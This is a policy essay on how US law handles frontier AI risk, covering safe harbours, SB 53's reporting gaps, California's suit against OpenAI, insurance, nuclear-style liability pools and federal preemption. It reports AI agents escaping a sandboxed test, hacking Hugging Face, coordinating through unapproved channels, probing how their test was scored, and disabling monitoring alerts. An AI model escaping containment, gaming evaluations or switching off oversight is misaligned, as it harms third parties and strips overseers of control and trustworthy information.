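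The federal RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes using their products, provided the developers publish technical details about the model and have not been reckless. It has little to do with catastrophes. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework is more relevant, because it would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Depending on how Congress worded it, that rule could block claims like the one against the extortionist's supplier. Both federal bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January.

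Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call safe harbours "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large the risks are or which precautions work reliably. A safe harbour limits what victims can demand of developers to today's idea of good practice, which gives developers less reason to improve on it.

A weaker protection avoids much of this problem. In Texas, a manufacturer that complied with a mandatory federal safety standard is presumed not liable for the risk the standard covers. The injured person can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld relevant information from the government.

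## One incident traced through every layer: the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment that should have had no connection to the internet. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). Agents running on them escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data. About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. No injuries have been reported.

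The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, which is the kind of behaviour legislators had worried about when they wrote the frontier laws. The attack was an early test of who has to act when a frontier model does something dangerous but well short of catastrophic.

### What OpenAI knew and disclosed

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion, on July 16, three days after it ended. OpenAI took until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and announced this the next day. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight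 (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, investigate the attack. They published reports alongside OpenAI's own on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had explained the attack as an attempt to get secret information that would help the agents cheat on their test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. The difference matters for designing tests that don't provoke the same behaviour.

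No frontier law required OpenAI to admit these investigators, and the company could have refused or chosen others.

OpenAI also promised tighter controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on catching misbehaviour early, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It restricted access to the research model, notified the affected organisations and paused some of its training. On September 16 it published a framework for disclosing similar incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered. This was useful because AI companies had often revealed other escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them (Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). But the commitment is voluntary, and OpenAI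 still decides what to investigate.

### Why California's frontier law did not apply

SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked. It covers unreleased models, and OpenAI is easily large enough to be subject to its heavier duties. But according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law's text, as reproduced by AGORA, explains most of that conclusion.

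| What a developer must report | How the attack compares |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results | No reported theft of OpenAI's weights and no reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack by agents outside their developer's control, but nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
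| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Debatable |

The injury requirement made most of the difference. Without it, OpenAI's loss of control would probably have been enough to require a report.

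The rule on deception doesn't require an injury, so the state's conclusion is less obvious there. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke through a barrier without deceiving anyone. But OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents worked together through channels it had not approved, and a court might consider that hiding from their developer.

The exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

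The hardest question is whether the attack showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". An attack by hundreds of agents on a real company is decent evidence that the danger was greater than people had thought. OpenAI could reply that the attack revealed an existing risk without increasing it. The statute does not define "increased", and officials may reasonably have decided that so uncertain an argument was not worth pursuing.

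Another of OpenAI's disclosures fits the rule on deception better. In early October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply, and OpenAI would have had to report it to California, provided the behaviour was deceptive and dangerous enough. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because incident reports are confidential.

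New York and Illinois have the same definition, so another attack like this one in 2027 would probably fall outside all three laws.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake in vetoing the stricter SB 1047 and signing the narrower law instead. The attack supports his view, because SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The incidents it listed included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested. Wiener predicted in February that the earlier bill's outside audits might return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

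On September 4, Wiener joined the sponsors of the country's other two frontier AI laws, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, in asking the leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They wrote that the pact should not replace government action, but that they expected the technology to move faster than governments could.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's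 development.

That proposal would address the July attack fairly directly, but a duty to monitor does not necessarily include a duty to report. An attack that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential information might also fall outside the proposal. The broader definition of a reportable incident that Newsom requested in September would cover more cases.

### How the states used their general laws

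State attorneys general were able to act without a frontier AI law. On August 3, fifteen of them sent OpenAI a letter demanding transparency (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They told the company to preserve everything relating to the attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). They also warned that OpenAI might have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

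The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena on August 24. Neither Iowa nor Alabama has a frontier AI law. Both attorneys general are Republicans, so the party that has led the effort to displace state AI laws was also using state law against an AI company.

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The investigation revealed that OpenAI had counted more than 80 times when its agents escaped its control in tests, according to IBTimes UK, though that doesn't mean they carried out 80 cyberattacks. OpenAI's public account of the July attack had not included this number.

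On November 16, Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court, in the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. He alleges in the 31-page complaint that OpenAI kept testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The July attack is the main example, but he also alleges that:

- OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June;
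- its agents entered software repositories and other websites without permission;
- some agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

The last two allegations also appear in TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. None of the allegations depends on SB 53's definition of an incident, because Bonta sued under two much older and broader bodies of law.

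### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "unlawful" because it violates another statute, and "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody can show they relied on it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's statements about the safety of its testing were misleading, and that the company broke the law by letting its agents into other organisations' systems.

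A general assurance that testing was secure is easier to challenge under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. SB 53's ban on misleading statements carries a maximum penalty 400 times as high, but it covers only statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's own safety framework.

Bonta wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. The complaint names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and leaves room to add others. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two would owe $400,000 in total. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in $400,000 in about five minutes.

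The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for each person a misleading statement reached. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after a judge had counted a very large number of violations at $1,250 each. Under the same approach, misleading a million Californians could cost each OpenAI defendant up to $2.5 billion. Bonta would have to show that OpenAI's statements about testing reached that many people, which would be harder than for a product brochure. Judges can also set a lower amount.

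The maximum penalty per violation varies by state. Florida asked for up to $10,000 when it sued OpenAI in June over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property use of a whole community or a considerable number of people. A traditional example is a company polluting a town's river. Officials can ask a court to end the nuisance even if no individual resident sues.

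States have tried to extend nuisance law to modern industries, with mixed results. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they eventually agreed to pay $305 million. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products.

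OpenAI's case is closer to the polluted river than either of those, since Bonta is complaining about what the company did on its own computers, not about how customers used something it sold. But the July attack hit one company and has ended, so he has to rely on the other incidents and the risk from continued testing to show a danger to the wider public.

The court would also have to weigh that danger against the value of OpenAI's work. Bonta argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the risk. OpenAI can fairly respond that developers must test whether a model can hack before they can decide how to protect the public from it. A ruling that discouraged such tests would leave everyone less informed, but a judge could avoid that by ordering better containment rather than fewer tests.

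### What California could win

The most important remedy is probably an injunction. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If he wins, a San Francisco judge could impose safety rules that no legislature has written. The rules would bind only OpenAI, but the judge could enforce them through contempt of court, a stronger threat than another small fine.

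Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It is hard to see how OpenAI profited from a failed test, though he could argue that inadequate safeguards let the company release products sooner.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports and new safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep cooperating with Bonta's office. He has a point about the wider industry, since Anthropic's models had also broken out of tests and entered three other organisations' systems. Bonta told TheWrap in September that he was examining both companies. But similar conduct by other companies wouldn't excuse a violation by OpenAI, and the court will have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions and statements were lawful.

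OpenAI may have a better argument about transparency. Bonta used several of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including the October report about disabled monitoring, and other developers could conclude that they should publish less. But he also complains that OpenAI has not answered his detailed questions, and a company that could avoid suits just by publishing reports would have little reason to fix anything.

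No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK described the suit, and there appear to have been no later filings by the end of November. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### What federal officials could do

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Senate inquiry can make documents and testimony public, but it can't fine a company or order it to change its tests. Hawley is a Republican, so from January he will be in the minority and will need Democratic support to compel anyone to testify.

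The obvious criminal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against breaking into computers. It fits the agents' conduct much better than OpenAI's. Prosecutors must generally prove that a person intentionally gained access without permission. Software cannot be guilty of a crime, and OpenAI's staff apparently meant the agents to stay inside the test.

The best precedent for a prosecutor is probably *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed far more computers than he expected. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he intended the unauthorised access, even if he did not intend the damage. OpenAI's staff apparently intended neither, and carelessness about whether agents might escape would not be enough under the statute. No federal charges appear to have followed.

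Hugging Face would have much the same problem if it sued under the act, which lets victims recover some of their losses but requires the same underlying violation.

No federal body had clear authority to make OpenAI report the attack, admit inspectors or keep its tests suspended until someone else had checked the repairs. The Commerce Department might have used export controls, as it had against Anthropic in June, but OpenAI's American staff could still have run the same tests. As part of its wider inquiry, the FTC can investigate whether OpenAI's assurances were deceptive, but it has no general power to approve a test environment.

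### What the attack reveals about the four tasks

SB 53's gap was mainly a drafting failure, because legislators named both cyberattacks and loss of control in the law but made most reports depend on injury or enormous damage. A legislature can fix that with a few words. Deciding where to set the new threshold will be harder, although even a small state office could have handled the 80 cases that OpenAI described to Bonta.

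Outside checks worked best when the checkers had both expertise and legal power, but none had enough of both. METR and Redwood Research understood the technology but depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Bonta could demand answers, but he did so only after the attack and says he still lacks many of them. An auditor with a legal right to inspect the test environment beforehand might have noticed its weaknesses, if the audit covered test environments.

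An official power to stop the models would not have helped much in July, when even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. It might have mattered afterwards, when OpenAI alone decided to resume work. Any government with the power to order a pause would also need someone who can judge when to lift it.

Hugging Face was the first to bear the cost of the attack, because it had to investigate and secure its systems. The California Attorney General's Office argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But even a complete victory for Bonta might not compensate Hugging Face. Civil penalties go to the government, and restitution under the Unfair Competition Law returns what a company took from people, not the cost of repairing the damage it caused. Hugging Face would probably have to bring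 its own claim for negligence or nuisance. For the nuisance claim, it would have to show that its harm was different in kind from the general public's, which should not be difficult because the agents broke into its systems.

The attack is an unusually favourable case for this mix of voluntary disclosure and general law. The victim understood computer security and announced the intrusion within days. OpenAI traced it to its own agents, cooperated with outside researchers and could afford almost any likely penalty. If a small developer's agents had broken into a rural hospital, the hospital might never have learned who was responsible, and the developer might have had little money to pay damages or penalties.

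One attack without reported casualties also can't show how well these institutions would cope with a catastrophe. If people had died, OpenAI would have had to report under SB 53, and courts would have faced much larger questions about negligence and compensation. Nor can this case show whether a stricter law would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI already had strong reasons to contain its agents and believed it had done so.

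## Who bears harm too large for a company to pay

OpenAI can afford whatever the July attack cost Hugging Face. But after a catastrophe, the developer could be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes), and victims who won their lawsuits could still collect very little.

### How limited assets change behaviour

An inability to pay affects a company's decisions long before any accident, as Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, an economic analysis of accident law. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that could cost him $100,000 exactly like one that could cost him $30,000, because he loses everything either way. If the harm is D and the company's assets and insurance come to W, a liable company pays min(D, W), the smaller of the two. Its share of the loss is

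min(D, W) / D

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and no insurance, and its new model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so its expected payment is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm. It would pay for a $50 billion accident in full, but for only 1 percent of a $10 trillion one.

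This distorts the developer's decision about whether to release the model. If the release would bring $500 million in benefits, all of it profit, society would be better off without it, but the developer would still release it because it would expect a $400 million gain. The developer would also take too little care. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected loss but save the developer only $50 million, so it wouldn't spend $60 million on one. Shavell found this effect weaker under negligence than under strict liability. The developer would also have little reason to insure itself, because full cover at a fair price would cost $1 billion, of which $900 million would pay for losses it would never have borne.

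Anthropic closely resembles the invented company. It had $131 billion on hand when it registered to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but it had committed roughly $800 billion to computing. Its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever it had left. If the suppliers had valid claims for $400 billion, half of that commitment, and ranked equally with victims owed $1 trillion, the victims would get about $94 billion of the cash. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion, but shares in a developer that had just caused a catastrophe would be worth very little.

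No law specifies who would bear the other $900 billion. Victims would bear much of it through lost income, lost property and untreated injuries. Their health, life and property insurers would pay up to the limits of their policies. State and federal governments would pay for the emergency response, public health care and disability benefits, and Congress might provide more. Eleven days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage and created a fund that eventually paid victims and their families about $7 billion. The response was quick and generous, but taxpayers paid for it, and the government had not charged the airlines for the protection beforehand.

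### Compulsory insurance

If the law made the hypothetical developer buy $1 trillion of insurance, a competent insurer would charge about $1 billion, and the developer would have to weigh the whole expected loss before releasing the model. But Shavell showed that this improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the company is and price the policy accordingly. Otherwise the insurer pays for the harm however careless the company is, and the company may take less care than it would with its own assets at stake. His example was a power company that skimps on training nuclear plant staff because its insurer can't tell. A frontier developer's precautions similarly depend on training methods, internal tests and staff judgement, which outsiders find hard to assess.

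Insurers can learn some of this. They often test an AI model in simulations before they cover it, which amounts to an informal audit, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. But the cover they offer is small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, provides up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic has warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

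Insurers worry most about many customers suffering the same loss at once. Car insurance works because one driver's crash doesn't cause thousands of others. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could hit every business that relies on it in the same week. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one provider's error. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways such losses could accumulate across different kinds of policy.

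Some insurers are therefore pulling back from risks they may already cover. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is covered by ordinary policies that don't mention AI. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion to a business's general liability policy for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in 49 states by the middle of the year. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file, and the broker Marsh has threatened to move its clients to other insurers if they do. Specialist policies have gaps too, as some exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out any frontier model.

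Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think these worries will prove exaggerated. They point out that cyber insurance also began with small, experimental policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They are probably right about everyday losses such as bad advice or a botched transaction, but a catastrophe is different because $16.6 billion is a sixtieth of the harm in the example.

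Compulsory insurance would make the most difference for smaller developers and mid-sized disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), by Cristian Trout, treats about $20 billion as a sum that insurers could feasibly cover, at least for the most part. With that much cover, the hypothetical developer could pay 12 percent of a $1 trillion loss instead of 10 percent. A start-up with $5 billion in assets that caused $25 billion in harm could pay for all of it instead of 20 percent. Trout finished this research before joining an AI insurer, a move he discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026).

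Lawmakers could require a minimum level of assets instead. A minimum high enough to cover the worst imaginable loss would keep out companies that could easily pay for the losses they are likely to cause. A $1 trillion minimum would exclude every frontier developer that isn't part of a technology giant.

### Larger damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages for near misses. These would make a developer pay before a catastrophe, while it is still solvent.

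The hypothetical developer's expected liability is $900 million less than the expected harm. Suppose the weakness that could cause the catastrophe also has a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller accident first. A court could make up the difference by adding $9 billion to the damages for that accident, because 10 percent of $9 billion is $900 million.

But if the chance of a smaller accident is only 0.5 percent, the extra damages would have to be $180 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that his approach struggles with dangers that are unlikely to produce warning shots. Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without doing much to prevent the large one. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, a jury would have to estimate how close the world had come to something worse, which experts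 can't do reliably.

The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual loss will rarely be valid. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. If the smaller accident did $20 million of damage, a $9 billion punitive award would be 450 times the loss, and most of it would reflect harm that hadn't happened. A legislature could try a civil penalty payable to the state instead, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

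### The nuclear industry's pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main American example of planning in advance for accidents too large for one company to pay for. Investors wouldn't build nuclear plants if a single accident could ruin them, so Congress capped their liability and arranged for others to pay part of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. The last column applies them to a hypothetical accident that causes $40 billion of damage to the public.

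| Layer | Who pays | Maximum | Share of a $40 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 participating reactors | About $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5 percent more, about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above that | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount | About $23.7 billion |

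The owners pay into the pool only after an accident, so the $15 billion is promised but not yet collected. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress has committed to considering further relief, but it has not committed to an amount or specified where the money would come from.

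The system has worked well on a small scale. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the private layer, and no accident has yet drawn on the industry pool.

*Catastrophic Liability* considers civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI. A similar scheme for AI would spare developers from having to find an insurer willing to sell them billions of dollars of cover. It would also give each developer a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety, since it would help pay for their accidents. Trout proposed a version of the nuclear model in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The developer alone would be strictly liable for a defined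 set of AI catastrophes, and the law would cap its liability and require insurance.

One objection to a cap is that it makes companies less careful. Trout replies that a company's assets already limit what it can lose, so a cap well above them, combined with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. That was a good answer for developers with a few billion dollars, but Anthropic's cash is now more than six times the $20 billion that insurers might cover. If the cap were low enough to insure, Anthropic would keep money that it could otherwise have to pay victims. Preventing that would take a higher cap, and nobody sells that much insurance.

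An AI pool would also have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. If six developers joined, each would have to contribute $2.5 billion to match the nuclear pool's $15 billion, or about $167 billion to cover $1 trillion. The developers might also all be in financial trouble at the same time, because a catastrophe caused by one model could drive customers away from the others.

Nuclear accidents are also easier to define and trace than AI catastrophes. They start at a licensed site with federal inspectors, and radiation can be measured. An AI catastrophe might involve a stolen copy of a model, a criminal and a badly protected water plant. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which incidents would qualify for cover. Definitions cause problems even for reactors. Owners must give up their main legal defences only if regulators declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence",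 and regulators decided that Three Mile Island wasn't one.

Critics regard Price-Anderson as an unjustified subsidy for nuclear power, while supporters value it for giving victims compensation they can count on and may receive sooner than through ordinary lawsuits (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Both can be right, because a cap on liability is worth money to plant owners, and an assured $16 billion is worth more to victims than a claim against one bankrupt utility.

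### A public backstop

Only the federal government could pay anything close to $1 trillion, and some people in the industry have called for it to back up AI developers' liability. Congress did something similar for terrorism insurance in 2002, after insurers began excluding attacks from their policies. Under that programme, the Treasury pays most of insurers' losses above a threshold and can recover some of the money through later surcharges on policyholders. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year.

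The long argument over a backstop for cyber insurance shows how hard it is to agree on the details. In 2023, Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* reported that the insurance market Lloyd's of London wanted a narrow scheme that left most business to private insurers, while a body representing corporate risk managers wanted one that covered every sector. Each had an evident commercial interest in its position.

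The main danger of a guarantee for AI is that developers would take larger risks at the public's expense. Charging them for the guarantee in advance would reduce this problem. In the example, a fair fee would be $900 million, the expected loss that the developer wouldn't pay. The fee should fall if the developer makes its model safer. Nobody can calculate such a fee accurately, and companies would lobby to lower it, but they pay no fee at all under the usual alternative, an improvised rescue after the disaster.

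A backstop pays victims when the developer can't, whereas a liability shield like the one in the White House's March 2026 framework takes away their claim and may leave them with nothing. Companies may want both. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, some in government and the industry oppose shields because fear of liability makes developers manage their risks.

### Who should bear the risk that remains

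People who disagree about these remedies often disagree about the more basic question of who should carry residual risk. There are at least four arguments about it.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the best-known one in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Applied to AI, it runs as follows:

1. The law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them.
2. Whoever has to pay for an accident will prevent it if prevention is cheaper.
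3. The cost should therefore fall on the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply.
4. For frontier AI, that party is the developer, which trains the model, tests it and decides when to release it.

Trout's case for strict liability rests largely on Calabresi's argument, and so does much of Weil's. The fourth step is the most vulnerable, because a company that sells synthetic DNA may be able to stop a biological attack more cheaply by screening its orders than a developer could by retraining a model. But the developer is in a good position to stop many different attacks at once, and when a model acts without instruction, the developer may be the only one who could have intervened. The second step fails if the developer can't pay the damages, so the argument needs insurance or some other remedy.

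A second view is that, in fairness, whoever profits from a dangerous activity should bear the losses it causes, especially if the people in danger never agreed to it and pose no similar danger in return. California's attorney general uses this idea to argue that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The best objection is Ramakrishnan's point that developers keep only part of the value they create. One reply is that a developer facing the full cost would raise its prices, so its customers would contribute too. But higher prices would recover nothing from investors who sold their shares before the disaster. Shavell suggests extending liability to parties that can control a company and have assets of their own, which for some developers would mean a parent company or a major shareholder.

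The government could also pay, on the ground that it allowed the activity. The argument is that officials could have forbidden a dangerous model but let it go ahead because they expected the country to benefit, and that a country which accepts a risk for its own benefit owes something to the few who are hurt. Hardly anyone in the AI debate makes this argument outright. The industry figures who want a federal backstop come closest, but they mostly complain about a shortage of insurance.

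The case for making taxpayers pay for harm from a model the government allowed is weak if officials never examined the model. No federal agency licenses frontier models, and if failing to ban a product counted as approving it, taxpayers would be responsible for every legal product that went wrong. The case is stronger for Claude Fable 5, which the Commerce Department took off the market and then allowed back, and it would be stronger still if the federal government stopped the states from regulating without setting rules of its own. Even then, victims probably couldn't sue, since federal law generally protects officials' policy decisions from injury claims.

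The last argument is that the loss should fall on whoever can absorb it with the least suffering. A loss that would ruin one family does much less damage if millions of people share it. Divided among all American households, $1 trillion would come to roughly $7,500 each, which is painful but survivable for most. Insurers can spread ordinary losses this way, but only the federal government can spread the largest. Supporters of Price-Anderson and of a public backstop for AI rely partly on this reasoning.

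When a loss is spread widely, nobody has much reason to prevent it. The usual answer is to separate compensating victims from disciplining the company. The government could pay victims at once and then recover as much as possible from the developer, even if that bankrupted the company. This would keep the developer's incentives as strong as they are now, but no stronger, because it still couldn't lose more than it had. To strengthen them, the government would have to charge the developer for the risk before an accident, which would mean estimating a risk that neither insurers nor developers know how to measure.

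If Congress did nothing, victims would bear most of the loss, even when the developer could afford to pay but had been careful. Nobody defends leaving the loss with victims unless they could easily have protected themselves.

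## The arguments for one national rule and for state rules

People in Ohio and Texas use the same frontier models, and a catastrophe could hurt people in both states, so it seems natural for one government to write the rules. The White House and much of the technology industry want Congress to write them and override state AI laws. Many state officials, including Republicans, also want Congress to act, but they want to keep their own laws.

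Almost everyone in this debate thinks the federal government should be involved. They disagree about whether a federal rule should replace state rules, and whether states should have to give up their rules before a federal one exists.

### What a national rule would solve

If a model trained in Texas helped someone release a pathogen in Ohio, the disease would spread beyond Ohio. A state that considers only its own residents may therefore choose the wrong safety rules. It may regulate too little if it is home to a large developer, because it gets the jobs and tax revenue while most of the danger falls on other states. A state with no developers may regulate too much, because companies elsewhere bear the cost.

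Keith reported that even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, told a panel on December 1 that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But a federal minimum that states could exceed would be enough to correct for states that do too little. Preventing states from exceeding it would be justified only if they regulated too much, and so far the frontier laws have mostly required companies to publish documents and report incidents.

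Supporters of preemption also object to one large state setting the rules for the rest. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, free-market groups warned Congress in January 2026 that "a small number of states risk effectively setting de facto national standards". The legal scholar Kevin Frazier likewise told a House subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development.

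It is reasonable to object on democratic grounds to California setting the standard for everyone, but that objection is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. If California does set the standard, companies have one rulebook to follow instead of fifty.

How much people in other states should object to California's rules depends on what those rules require. Ohioans lose very little when SB 53 makes a developer publish a safety framework. But if California could order an emergency shutdown, as the recommendations Newsom released in November propose, its officials could take a model away from Ohioans, who can't vote them out. The argument for a national rule is therefore weak against SB 53 but much stronger against the laws that might follow it. Ohioans do have votes in Congress, which can override California whenever its members agree on something better.

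The federal government also knows more about weapons, foreign hackers and the models than the states do. CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with five leading developers, and no state has anything similar. These advantages are a good reason for federal officials to do the testing, but not for states to stop collecting incident reports. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, questioned on the December panel whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

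Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) criticises four governors for demanding a say in AI regulation while doubting that government understands AI well enough to regulate it. Their doubt, however, applies to the federal government as well as to the states.

### What different rules cost

Companies complain most about the cost of following different rules in different states. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. He argued that small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from states where compliance is difficult.

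That conflict exists, but it has little to do with frontier models. Large developers can usually meet all three frontier laws by following the strictest. The cost of compliance could grow quickly if states required different safety tests or auditors.

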